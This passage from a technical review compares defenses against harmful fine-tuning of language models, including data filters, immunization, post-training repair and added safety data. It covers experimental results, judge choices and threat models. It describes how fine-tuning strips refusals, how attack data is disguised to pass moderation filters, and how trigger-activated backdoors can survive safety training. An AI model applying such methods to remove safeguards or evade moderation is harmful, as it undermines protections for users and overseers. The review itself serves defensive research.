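In the Antidote experiments, Huang and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of passes on GSM8K with a harmful ratio of 20%. Each table cell gives the harmful score, then task accuracy. LDIFS is a fine-tuning-stage defense that penalizes changes to the model's internal representations.

| Defense | Rate 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
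| None | 70.3 / 14.0 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 79.8 / 23.3 |
| RepNoise | 70.1 / 12.6 | 79.0 / 24.9 | 80.2 / 23.5 | 75.5 / 24.7 |
| Vaccine | 66.0 / 10.9 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 77.5 / 25.8 |
| Lisa | 55.0 / 5.7 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 77.3 / 24.7 |
| LDIFS | 56.1 / 4.8 | 59.0 / 5.4 | 68.5 / 6.1 | 78.5 / 14.1 |
| Antidote | 61.8 / 11.2 | 65.6 / 17.5 | 65.3 / 16.1 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

The best method by harmful score alone depends on the rate. Vaccine is best at 10⁻⁷, with 46.5%, Lisa at 10⁻⁶, LDIFS at 10⁻⁵ and Antidote at the two higher rates.

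Much of this difference disappears after accounting for task accuracy. LDIFS looks safe at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ largely because the model has learned almost no mathematics, which no customer would accept. A better comparison uses learning rates that give each defense about the same accuracy. At an accuracy of 14% to 16%, the harmful score is 64.4% for Lisa (at 10⁻⁵), 65.3% for Antidote (at 10⁻⁴) and 70.3% for the undefended model (at 10⁻⁶). Antidote's advantage over no defense is therefore 12.5 points when both use 10⁻⁴, but only about 5 points if the provider can lower the learning rate instead. At an accuracy of 20% to 22%, Antidote's advantage is larger, with a harmful score of 68.8% compared with 73.2% for Lisa and 77.8% for no defense.

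The number of passes matters in a similar way. Between one pass and 40, Lisa's harmful score rose from 55.4% to 75.0%, while Antidote's rose only from 61.5% to 63.6%. Lisa lost much of its protection, but the longer training also raised its accuracy on the task from 4.5% to 24.4%. Antidote's accuracy stayed at about 14%.

A defense can also look safer on a small dataset when the model has not learned the task. With 2,000 examples based on film reviews, Lisa's harmful score was 54.0%, well below Antidote's 62.8%, but its accuracy was 49.5%, about what guessing would give with two labels. Antidote's accuracy was 93.1%. With 3,000 examples, the model trained with Lisa learned the task, and its harmful score rose to 64.3%, slightly above Antidote's.

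Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Surgery* compares only fine-tuning-stage defenses, so it can't show whether immunization or repair is better, but it tests Llama-3-8B at three learning rates. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the Surgery method had a harmful score of 8.9% and an accuracy of 68.5% on GSM8K, the best combination in the test. At ten times that rate, its harmful score rose to 23.3% and its accuracy fell to 6.2%. AsFT, another defense, which limits how far the model moves from its safety-trained state, had a harmful score of 19.3% and an accuracy of 71.7%. The undefended model's accuracy also fell, to 8.7%, so a provider would probably avoid this rate anyway.

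### Changing the questions, the attack data or the model

Whether a defense appears to work can depend on the test questions, even when the training settings are fixed. Wang and colleagues also tested Llama2-7B on AdvBench and on Sorry-Bench, another public set of harmful requests. With 10% harmful data in the upload, Vaccine raised the harmful score on AdvBench from 17.7% to 49.6%, but lowered the share of Sorry-Bench requests that the model fulfilled from 57.5% to 49.8%.

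The source of the attacker's data also matters. Wang and colleagues replaced the BeaverTails examples in the upload with harmful examples from another collection, LLM-LAT, and tested the models on AdvBench again. At p = 10%, Vaccine now lowered the score from 84.8% to 73.7%. Panacea still had the lowest score, but it rose from 1.5% with BeaverTails to 41.7% with LLM-LAT. Panacea uses harmful examples from BeaverTails to find its correction, so the original attack, which used the same collection, was probably too easy a test.

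Results also differ between models. The table shows harmful score and GSM8K accuracy for two newer models at p = 10%.

| Defense | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 / 50.3 | 12.5 / 65.6 |
| Vaccine | 35.6 / 35.5 | 9.0 / 53.9 |
| RepNoise | 48.7 / 52.8 | 33.6 / 64.6 |
| Booster | 26.4 / 52.6 | 13.5 / 65.6 |
| Antidote | 22.2 / 61.0 | 9.6 / 65.2 |
| Panacea | 10.7 / 52.1 | 5.2 / 65.4 |

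RepNoise helped on Llama2-7B but made Gemma and Qwen less safe. Booster was the best immunization method on Gemma and Vaccine was the best on Qwen, although Vaccine lowered Qwen's accuracy by nearly 12 points. The repair methods were more consistent, and both lowered the harmful score on all three models. Antidote also raised accuracy on Gemma, which is surprising because it deletes parameters.

All of these models are small and at least two years old. None of the experiments included the larger models that companies now sell, which may behave differently.

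### Tuning and judges

In the Antidote, Panacea, SafeGrad and Surgery papers, the new method had the lowest average harmful score across the harmful ratios tested. This is partly because researchers publish methods that work, but uneven tuning probably contributes too.

The Surgery experiments show how much tuning can affect a defense's ranking. Surgery adds a penalty to training, and the user must choose the penalty's strength, λ. On Qwen2.5-14B, Surgery had a harmful score of 11.3% with λ = 300, the best of the five values tried. With λ = 500 the score was 22.2%, worse than all six rival defenses (17.2% to 21.1%), so another group that chose this value could accurately report that Surgery came last.

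Lisa was barely better than no defense in one paper and nearly as good as SafeGrad in another, although both papers tested Llama-3-8B on film reviews mixed with harmful data. Yi and colleagues measured average harmful scores of 2.9% for SafeGrad, 50.2% for Lisa and 53.1% for no defense, over harmful ratios from 5% to 25%. In the Surgery experiments, at a ratio of 10%, the scores were 16.1% for SafeGrad, 18.7% for Lisa and 34.2% for no defense.

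Yi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, as the judge, while the Surgery experiments used the BeaverTails model. The training recipes probably explain more of the difference than the judges do, because a stricter judge would tend to raise every score, and here SafeGrad's score went up while Lisa's went down. Yi and colleagues used LoRA and ten passes, whereas the Surgery experiments trained all the parameters for five.

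Unfamiliarity with the rival methods is an unlikely explanation, because Tiansheng Huang co-wrote both papers and the one that introduced Lisa. His involvement makes it more likely that the teams ran these methods correctly. He also co-wrote the Vaccine, Booster, Antidote and Panacea papers, so the Panacea paper's comparison of Antidote with Vaccine and Booster isn't simply a contest between rival groups. But this overlap also means that much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers with similar habits, such as relying on BeaverTails for the safety data, the attack and the judge.

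Judges can still distort a comparison within a single test. Hossain and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". A model that gave harmful instructions and then warned that they were illegal would be counted as refusing. In one published example, a model asked for a password-cracking program said it could not supply one, but then discussed password files and included some code. The phrase list would count this as a refusal, while GPT-4o-mini gave it 3 out of 5. A defense that teaches a model to add warnings would therefore look better under the phrase list than under GPT-4o-mini.

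### Computing cost on the same hardware

The Antidote paper also reports how long defenses from three stages take on the same kind of GPU. Ordinary safety training took 0.92 hours and each fine-tuning job took 0.78. Vaccine added 0.92 hours to the safety training and RepNoise added 1.05. Antidote added 0.04 hours, or about two and a half minutes, to each job. Vaccine therefore adds less total time than Antidote after 23 jobs, and RepNoise does after about 26.

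For a busy service, immunization clearly takes less computing time, but in these experiments it gave no protection once 5% of the data was harmful. Two and a half minutes per job also adds little to 47 minutes of fine-tuning. Lisa added about a minute per job, but it raised the memory needed for fine-tuning from 33 to 53 gigabytes, which could force a provider to use more expensive GPUs. Antidote needed no more memory than the undefended process.

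### The missing filter

None of the tests described here compares a data filter, an immunized model and a repaired model under the same attack. Hossain and colleagues left out filters, as did Huang and colleagues in their main comparisons for Antidote and Wang and colleagues in theirs for Panacea.

Shen and colleagues report that filtering with SEAL raised the win rate by 8.5 points on Llama-3-8B and 9.7 points on Merlinite-7B compared with random selection. A win rate can't be converted into a harmful score, so these gains can't be compared with Antidote's harmful score. *Surgery* discusses SEAL as earlier work but doesn't test it. Of the methods it tests, DSS is the closest to a filter. DSS identifies harmful examples or tokens and keeps the model from learning them. Across harmful ratios from 0 to 20%, it had an average harmful score of 16.9%, compared with 13.9% for Lisa and 23.1% for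 no defense.

The Bayesian Data Scheduler, which gives suspect examples less weight, can be roughly compared with immunization. Hu and colleagues describe Booster, an immunization method, as the best existing method and report that the scheduler improves on earlier results by over 50% on average across harmful-data ratios from 0 to 1, and by 74.4% at a ratio of 0.9.

Hu and colleagues report exactly the same harmful scores for their undefended model on film reviews as the Booster paper does, both with clean data and at p = 10%, which suggests that they copied its set-up or reused its results. If so, their method's scores of 1.2% to 1.6% can reasonably be compared with Booster's 8.3%. The comparison doesn't show what filtering would achieve by itself, however, because the scheduler adds training on refusals.

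One reason for the missing tests is that both Wang and colleagues and *Surgery* assume that the provider can't separate the harmful examples in an upload from the benign ones, which would make a filter useless. That assumption fits a skilled attacker, but the harmful examples in their experiments come from BeaverTails or an enriched version of it. An ordinary classifier would remove most of these, since the survey by Huang and colleagues found that the BeaverTails moderation model catches about 92% of harmful examples.

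The published figures allow a rough estimate of how a filter would have performed in the Panacea experiments. The same moderation model would lower the harmful ratio p from 20% to about 2%, as calculated earlier. Wang and colleagues measured harmful scores of 5.2% at p = 0 and 27.5% at p = 5% without a defense. Interpolating linearly between them gives a harmful score of about 14% at p = 2%.

The true figure may well be higher, but if the score only increases with p, it can't exceed 27.5%. That limit is below Panacea's 34.8% and about half of RepNoise's 54.0%, the best immunization result at that ratio. At p = 10%, the straight line gives about 9% and the limit is again 27.5%, so a filter might or might not beat Panacea's 20.1%.

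This estimate assumes that the harmful examples a filter misses do no more damage than average ones, and that the attacker doesn't try to disguise them. It also depends on the moderation model used as the judge in the Panacea experiments. If a provider used that model as the filter too, the harmful examples left in the training data would mostly be ones it can't detect, and the fine-tuned model's answers might be harmful in ways it also misses. A test would need a separate judge, preferably with people checking a sample of the answers.

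## Whether filtering helps when the data are benign

When a customer uploads nothing harmful, anything a filter for harmful content removes is a false alarm. Repair looks better suited to this case because it acts on the model after fine-tuning. Advocates of filtering reply that some benign examples are riskier than others, and that a filter can find them by their closeness to harmful examples in a model's internal representations.

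Huang and colleagues reason about which kind of data each defense should suit, based on how it works. Booster and similar immunization methods simulate an attack with harmful examples, so they should work best against harmful data. Filters such as SEAL and SAFT should too, because they are designed for datasets with a few harmful examples among benign ones. Fine-tuning methods that keep the model close to its safety-trained state should help against both harmful and benign data, because both kinds change the model's parameters. Repair should also help against both, since it doesn't depend on which data caused the damage.

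Huang and colleagues infer this tentatively from how the methods are designed. They don't think the published experiments settle the question. SEAL and SAFT, for example, had been tested only on harmful data, and RESTA only on benign data.

Antidote's results also go against the argument, since its repair did not undo the damage from benign fine-tuning. Antidote deletes the parameters that matter most for harmful text, and benign training may have changed different ones. So whether a repair method works can depend on what caused the damage, even if the provider never looks at the customer's data.

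### How much damage benign data do

Huang and colleagues found that training on film reviews barely affected refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that training on general instructions did far more damage. They started with the released, safety-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and made two more versions of each by adding safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then trained all the parameters on Alpaca examples, which contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The table shows attack success, the percentage of HEx-PHI requests for which GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answer unsafe.

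| Model | Before | After 100 benign examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen, 256 extra | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 |

At these settings, training on 100 examples updates the parameters only 25 times. Fine-tuning on Dolly, the other set of general instructions, did similar damage, with attack success between 64.5% and 79.6% after 100 examples.

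The training was unusually harsh, though. The released Llama model's accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would score 25%, so no customer would want the model trained on 5,000 examples. With LoRA, 100 examples left attack success at 2.4% and MMLU accuracy at 68.2%. After 5,000 examples, attack success reached 44.8%, while accuracy was still 65.3%. This last result is the most worrying for a provider because the model has lost much of its safety but still works well.

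The type of data probably explains some of the disagreement with the film-review results. Learning to label reviews gives a model no practice at answering open requests, whereas training on Alpaca teaches it to comply with all kinds of requests.

### Finding the risky benign examples

LARF, a filter that Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, designed for benign data, looks for examples that the model represents in the same way as compliance with a harmful request. It uses the layer whose strength most affects how often the model refuses. The provider averages that layer's representations over harmful questions with compliant answers to get r_unsafe, and over the same questions with refusals to get r_safe. Each uploaded example, with representation r_i, then receives the score

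score_i = cos(r_i, r_unsafe) − cos(r_i, r_safe).

An example with cosines of 0.7 and 0.4 scores 0.3 and ranks as riskier than one with cosines of 0.5 and 0.6, which scores −0.1.

The highest-ranked examples are riskier than random ones. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised attack success on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39.0%, while 1,000 random examples raised it to 18.5%. With Dolly, the figures were 85.0% and 51.0%.

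However, removing the worst examples may not make a model safe, even if those examples do a lot of damage together. When Li and colleagues filtered ordinary task data, the gains over random selection were small. They measured attack success on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests chosen because fine-tuned models often answer them. For Llama-3-8B, attack success was 28.0% with random selection and 22.0% with filtering on programming data, 29.3% and 28.8% on medical data, and 18.8% and 18.0% on mathematics. For Llama-3.1-8B, filtering lowered it by 4.3 points on programming data and 0.8 points on medical data, but did not lower it on mathematics. If most of the damage comes from many examples that each do a little, a filter can't remove it without removing most of the uploaded data.

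Guo and colleagues tested this more directly by training only on the examples that should be safest. They computed the cosine between each Alpaca example's gradient and the gradient of known harmful examples, and kept the 100 examples with the lowest values. After training on these, attack success on the released Llama model was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. For the two versions with extra safety training, the rates were 54.2% compared with 83.0%, and 54.6% compared with 63.4%.

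They also tried ranking examples by how much of an outlier each one was. For the model with the most safety training, the 100 examples ranked safest did more damage than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%).

Careful selection helps, but the model still answers more than half of harmful requests. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA helped the released Llama model far more, at least with 100 examples.

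### The result from audio models

The strongest result for filtering benign data comes from models that accept speech. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, mainly on SD-QA, a set of 6,083 spoken factual questions. Each model has an encoder that turns sound into numbers and a language model that processes them. The researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained the language model with LoRA.

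One version of their filter works on what the speaker says:

1. Transcribe the benign recordings, and compute an embedding for each transcript and each harmful request.
2. For each benign recording i, find its distance to the nearest harmful request j: d_i = min over j of (1 − cos(e_i, h_j)), where e_i and h_j are the two embeddings.
3. Discard the recordings with the smallest distances and fine-tune on the audio of the rest.

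Another version compares how the recordings sound, including the speaker's voice and intonation.

Reversing the filter shows how much the choice of data can matter. When Roh and colleagues trained Kimi-Audio on only the 25% of recordings closest in meaning to harmful requests, its jailbreak rate reached 87.1%, compared with 5.4% when they used a random 25%. The jailbreak rate is the share of spoken harmful requests that produced an answer the HarmBench classifier marked as harmful.

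The next table shows jailbreak rates when filtering kept 75% of the recordings, chosen either at random or by distance in meaning. The harmful requests included 520 from AdvBench and 939 from SafetyBench, a broader set.

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Random 75% | Farthest 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, AdvBench | 4.6% | 32.7% | 0.8% |
| Kimi-Audio, SafetyBench | 14.2% | 25.5% | 5.4% |
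| Audio Flamingo 3, AdvBench | 7.7% | 24.6% | 2.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, SafetyBench | 11.7% | 24.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, AdvBench | 0.2% | 11.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SafetyBench | 3.4% | 21.9% | 17.1% |

The filter beat random selection in every row. Roh and colleagues describe the resulting rates as near zero, which is fair for AdvBench but not for SafetyBench, where Qwen2.5-Omni still answered five times as many requests as before fine-tuning. They suggest that a model with such a low starting rate is fragile to further training on any data.

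The results are also inconsistent. Random selection gave Kimi-Audio an AdvBench rate of 32.7% with 75% of the data but 2.9% with 50%. With 50% of the data, the filter raised the model's SafetyBench rate to 23.3%, compared with 12.5% for random selection.

The lower SafetyBench rates reported for Qwen2.5-Omni after filtering by sound, 6.54% with half the data and 1.73% with three quarters, are probably copying errors. They are identical to the AdvBench figures, and they are possible shares of AdvBench's 520 requests but not of SafetyBench's 939.

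A provider would also have to find the right measure of distance for each model, because distance in meaning identified the most damaging recordings for Kimi-Audio, while distance in sound worked better for Qwen2.5-Omni. The harmful requests all came from one speech synthesizer, so a filter based on sound may partly be detecting that synthesizer's voice.

The filter's choices would also be hard to explain to a customer. With one encoder, a question about when the polio vaccine was developed ranked among the riskiest recordings because its representation was close to that of a request for help hacking a corporate network. Roh and colleagues also tested general ability only on the most damaged models, so they didn't measure how well the filtered ones performed.

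### Repairing benign damage with a few refusals

If benign training interrupts refusals without erasing them, repair should be easy. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. After 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

After LoRA fine-tuning, the repair had little effect on general ability, changing scores on three tests by about two points at most. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the repair cut accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from 66.5% to 55.8% for the most safety-trained Llama model and from 78.6% to 65.5% for Qwen. The repair restored the Llama models' refusals but not their lost ability, as their exam scores stayed close to guessing. These tests don't measure whether the repaired models also began to refuse harmless requests.

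Guo and colleagues partly restored refusals without further training by making the damaged Llama models begin every answer with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9% for the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with 10,000. They argue that the models must still have the safety knowledge they need, because a fixed phrase can't supply it.

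That conclusion is slightly premature. A model with no safety training might also continue an apology with a refusal, because text that starts that way usually does. The difference between the two models is better evidence, because both received the same benign training and the same phrase. The much lower rate in the second model therefore suggests that some of its additional safety training survived.

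Guo and colleagues also decoded each layer's state in the damaged model, just before the first word of the answer, as if it were the last layer's. They then compared the strongest refusal word with the strongest compliance word. Refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, but compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. Roh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about audio models, which they think still recognize harmful requests but no longer refuse them. Instructing their most damaged models to refuse such requests lowered the models' AdvBench jailbreak rates from between 24% and 66% to below 1%.

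Guo and colleagues copied the last layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance. This result shows less than it seems to. A model does very little computation after its last layer, so copying that state almost guarantees that the damaged model will produce the same first word as the safe one.

The other experiment measured sharpness, λ, the sensitivity of refusals to small changes in the parameters. Moving the parameters a short distance α in the most sensitive direction changes the refusals by about ½λα². After 100 benign examples, λ had risen by a factor of 11.2 in the output part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for science questions. But Guo and colleagues estimated λ from the gradients of the loss on refusals, which are larger in a model that has stopped refusing, so the increase may be a result of the damage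 rather than its cause.

A useful control would be to give the same 10 safety examples to a model that had never had safety training. If it learned to refuse just as quickly, the fast recovery would be little evidence of how much safety training survived fine-tuning. This hardly matters to a provider, since the repair takes only 10 examples either way.

Guo and colleagues tested only benign data, so it is less clear whether this works as well after harmful fine-tuning. Harmful examples train the model directly to comply with requests it is supposed to refuse. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) claim in *Safety at One Shot* that a single safety example fully restores safety however many harmful examples the model has trained on. But their OneShot method, described earlier, restored little safety after the largest attack in the TRACE tests, which is a good reason not to assume that 50 refusals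 would undo a serious attack.

### Adding safety data instead of deleting examples

GR-SAP, which Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, introduced, protects the model during fine-tuning without judging the customer's examples at all. Mixing safety data into the upload is an old idea, but companies rarely publish the data they used for safety training. GR-SAP has the model write a substitute:

1. Prompt the safety-trained model to produce safety-related questions, then have it answer them.
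2. Drop questions that are garbled, trivial, repetitive or off the subject.
3. Use a moderation model to find unsafe answers, and replace them with safe ones.
4. Mix the result with the customer's data, so that it makes up 10% of the training examples.

Fang and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed, so in a job with 1,000 examples, 100 safety examples would replace 100 task examples. A provider could instead keep all 1,000 of the customer's examples and add 111 safety examples, which would also make up about 10% of the total.

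They fine-tuned four models on five benign tasks, covering mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. The table gives the harmful score, assigned by a moderation model and averaged across the tasks. For comparison, they also mixed in BeaverTails or AEGIS, another public safety dataset, at the same ratio.

| Model | Nothing added | BeaverTails | AEGIS | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 1.0% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
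| Llama 3 | 6.3% | 31.6% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.4% | 42.2% | 11.8% | 10.7% |
| Mistral | 45.5% | 43.4% | 12.8% | 13.7% |

Mixing in BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe, which fits Choi and colleagues' finding that answers labeled benign in that dataset can still damage safety. A provider that adds safety data as a precaution therefore has to be careful about its quality. Of the four models, only OLMo2 has had its original safety data released by its developers, and mixing that data in gave a score of 0.6%, about the same as GR-SAP.

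Most of the improvement on Llama 3 came from step 3. The harmful score was 6.0% when Fang and colleagues left the model's own answers unchanged, 5.0% when they deleted the unsafe answers, and 0.6% when they replaced them. So training the model on its own answers helped little, and GR-SAP worked mainly by teaching it to refuse requests it had previously answered.

More safety data isn't always better. After Llama 3 was trained on GSM8K, its harmful score on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, was 0.9% when safety data made up 10% of the training data and 8.1% when it made up nearly 30%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data add noise. Lisa, which also trains on safety examples during fine-tuning, did worse than plain fine-tuning in SafeTuneBed's benign condition.

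For most combinations of model and task, GR-SAP changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. The exception was Mistral, whose accuracy fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions. Fang and colleagues compared GR-SAP only with other safety data, so it isn't clear whether mixing in 10% safety data during training works better than adding a few dozen refusals afterwards.

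## Which defenses remain when users control the data and the training

In nearly every experiment so far, a single provider did the safety training, ran the fine-tuning and hosted the finished model. In practice, different parties often do these jobs, and each can apply a defense only at a stage it controls.

Huang and colleagues tabulate what attackers and defenders control in several situations. They list both sides as having partial control over a fine-tuning service, because the user supplies the data and the provider trains the model. The version below separates control of the data from control of the training and adds a service that is not allowed to inspect its customers' data.

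| Situation | Safety training | Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning procedure | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | Provider | User, but the provider can remove examples | Provider | Provider |
| Service with private data | Provider | User | Provider | Provider |
| Open-weight release | Developer | User | User | User |
| Company deploying a model that someone else fine-tuned | Original developer | Whoever fine-tuned it | Whoever fine-tuned it | Company |

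Providers have less control over the training procedure than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues assume that users have no say in the training settings, but Li and colleagues point out in the TRACE paper that commercial services let customers choose the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Providers can still limit the range of values customers can choose.

The next table shows who could apply each defense. It lists honest and hostile users of open-weight models separately because they have the same powers but use them differently.

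| Situation | Data filtering | Immunization | Repair | Screening prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Service with private data | Provider, if software may scan the data | Provider | Provider | Provider, if the customer allows it |
| Open weights, honest user | User | Developer | User | User |
| Open weights, hostile user | Nobody | Developer | Nobody | Nobody |
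| Company deploying someone else's model | Too late | Too late | Company, if it has the weights | Company |

In several of these situations, the available defense is weak.

### When the provider runs the training

An ordinary fine-tuning service is the easiest case to defend because the provider can use every defense. It hosts the model, so it can screen prompts and answers after deployment as well as filter uploads. According to Huang and colleagues, once companies began to filter uploads, researchers designed harmful examples that moderation models would pass. But in one such attack, examples disguised to pass one moderation model did poorly against another, and the researchers hadn't tested the attack against a provider that also screens prompts and answers. A provider that uses different models for filtering uploads and screening answers would therefore probably catch some of what the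 filter missed, but not everything, since other attacks also disguise the fine-tuned model's answers.

A service with private data is harder to defend. A hospital, for example, might forbid the provider's staff to read its records. Software still has to read the records to train on them, so if the hospital agreed, an automatic filter could run in the same place and delete examples without showing them to anyone. But the provider couldn't check a sample of the deleted examples by hand, which is one of the main attractions of filtering.

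If the customer refuses even an automatic filter, the provider can still use immunization and repair. It can also use defenses that change the fine-tuning algorithm without judging individual examples, such as mixing in refusals.

TRACE suits this situation well because the provider can add the same patch to every model without looking at the upload. With older repairs such as RESTA, the provider would need to measure accuracy on the customer's task to choose the right strength. If it asked the customer to run that test, a malicious customer could claim that every strong repair had ruined the model, in the hope of getting a weak one.

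Li and colleagues assume that the customer can send prompts to the repaired model but never receives its weights or the patch. If the service hands over the weights, the customer can fine-tune the model again, just as with an open-weight release.

### Do only measures taken before release remain for open weights?

Huang and colleagues say that the developer of an open-weight model can defend it only by changing its safety training. Every defense applied after the download needs the user's cooperation, so only something already in the weights can restrain a user who won't cooperate. Huang and colleagues are pessimistic about changing the safety training too, because pretraining has already given the model harmful knowledge.

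This is correct for hostile users, but the developer has options besides immunization. It could filter the pretraining data before release. It could also keep the weights private and offer fine-tuning as a service, which would restore all the defenses in the first row of the table.

The argument also leaves out honest users. A clinic, for example, might fine-tune a downloaded model on its own records and want it to keep refusing dangerous requests. The clinic can filter its data, test the result and repair it if necessary. Repair may be easy, since Guo and colleagues used 10 to 50 safety examples to restore refusals after benign fine-tuning. The developer could help by publishing a filter, a set of refusals or a ready-made patch along with the weights. These measures would help people who damage their models by accident, though they wouldn't stop someone who wanted an unsafe model.

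Immunization may also work better when users are honest than when they are hostile. An honest user, such as a clinic, has no reason to look for training settings that defeat the protection, although it might choose some by chance.

Huang and colleagues question whether developers need to defend models that users train for themselves. A user who breaks the safety training of a downloaded model also deploys it, so the developer isn't clearly responsible for what it produces. They add that no defense could stop a user from taking a model that was already unsafe and falsely claiming to have made it from the developer's release.

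This objection is mainly about blame, and the survey isn't entirely consistent on that. Its discussion of open-source models holds the publisher partly liable for failing to remove harmful text from the pretraining data. The objection also has little force if the concern is that the model might help someone cause serious harm, since the harm would be the same whoever was liable. But it points to a limit on what any one developer can achieve, because protecting a model does little good if people can easily get an unprotected one that is just as capable.

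### Deploying a model that someone else fine-tuned

A company that downloads a finished model cannot filter the data that went into it, but it can ask to see that data or choose a different model. If it fine-tunes the model further, it can filter its own data. It can also try to repair the model, and Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on this kind of model.

Huang and colleagues think this situation is more realistic to defend than an open-weight release with a hostile user, because the company still decides which model to deploy and how to run it. They are mainly concerned about a publisher that has hidden a backdoor in the model, which makes it drop its refusals when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The company doesn't know the trigger, so it may miss the backdoor in its safety tests.

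Repair can be tried here too, but it may not work. The survey cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which later safety training failed to remove a backdoor. TRACE, SPECTRA and the other repairs described earlier were developed for models whose loss of refusals is easier to see, and their results don't show whether they would remove a backdoor.

A company that only rents access to a model doesn't have the weights, so it can't repair the model. It has to rely on testing the model and screening its inputs and outputs.

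### Immunization against attackers it did not anticipate

Of the three defenses, only immunization can restrain a hostile user of an open-weight model. Its value there depends on how well it works when the attacker trains the model in a way the developer didn't expect.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested this more extensively than most, attacking their TAR models for biosecurity in 26 ways and those for chemical security and cybersecurity in 24 ways each. The attacks differed in the data, the number of steps, the learning rate, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and whether they trained all the parameters. TAR withstood a wide range of these attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues attribute the exceptions mentioned earlier, which included methods that train few parameters, to TAR's sensitivity to the choice of simulated attacks.

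In 2024, Qi and colleagues published a more critical evaluation of RepNoise and TAR, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Huang and colleagues report that it found both methods could become much less effective, sometimes enough to contradict their creators' claims of durability. Protection could fail after small changes to the fine-tuning data, the order of the examples, the prompt format, the training software or the learning-rate schedule. Users can make such changes without intending to defeat a defense. Qi and colleagues recommended that developers limit their claims to avoid misleading readers about how well a method works.

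Huang and colleagues say that the evaluation's claims have become very controversial. Part of the disagreement may be about how much the original papers claimed. Both papers reported attacks that their methods did not reliably withstand. Rosati and colleagues also found that RepNoise had no effect on safety when a model is simply answering prompts, and concluded that it would supplement other defenses, not replace them. The remaining dispute was over how easily the two methods failed and whether they could still be called durable.

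### The price of TAR's resistance

A defense can also resist an attack by leaving the model useless. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure safety and general ability together, and do so throughout the attack and not only at the end. For each step t of harmful fine-tuning, they define

- S(t), the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong,
- C(t), its average accuracy on three general tests.

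The tamper resistance integral adds up the product S(t) × C(t) over the whole attack. A model gets a high score only if it lacks the hazardous knowledge and is still capable. The reported scores are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the 500 steps of the attack.

Suppose the product is 0.5 until a model's protection fails and 0.2 afterwards. Over a 500-step attack, a model that fails at step 400 averages (400 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.2) / 500 = 0.44, while one that fails at step 50 averages 0.23. A test run only at the end of the attack would rate the two models the same.

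Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models, including three versions of Llama 3 8B with different defenses. One used TAR. Another used latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs the model's internal states during training, much as Vaccine does. The third used representation rerouting (RR), which disrupts the model's representations of hazardous material.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.358 |
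| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defense | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with RR | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

TAR came last of all 11, even though Dahlgren and Muhamed had adapted their four attacks from those in the TAR paper. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. The safety figure is suspiciously high, because it means the model answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, when guessing among four choices would give 25%. A model that had merely lost its knowledge of biology would do about as well as guessing, so this one was probably no longer giving valid answers, which would make it useless to legitimate users as well as attackers.

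The rest of the ranking is weaker evidence about defenses. LAT's lead over the undefended model is tiny on tests of only 100 questions each, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the undefended model is Llama 3.1 and the defended ones are Llama 3. A model that never learned much biology also gets a high S(t) without resisting the attack, which may partly explain why two small models with no special defense ranked highest. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest another reason for Phi-3's result, that its synthetic training data made it more robust. Subtracting each model's pre-attack results would help distinguish these explanations.

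### Changing one part of the attack at a time

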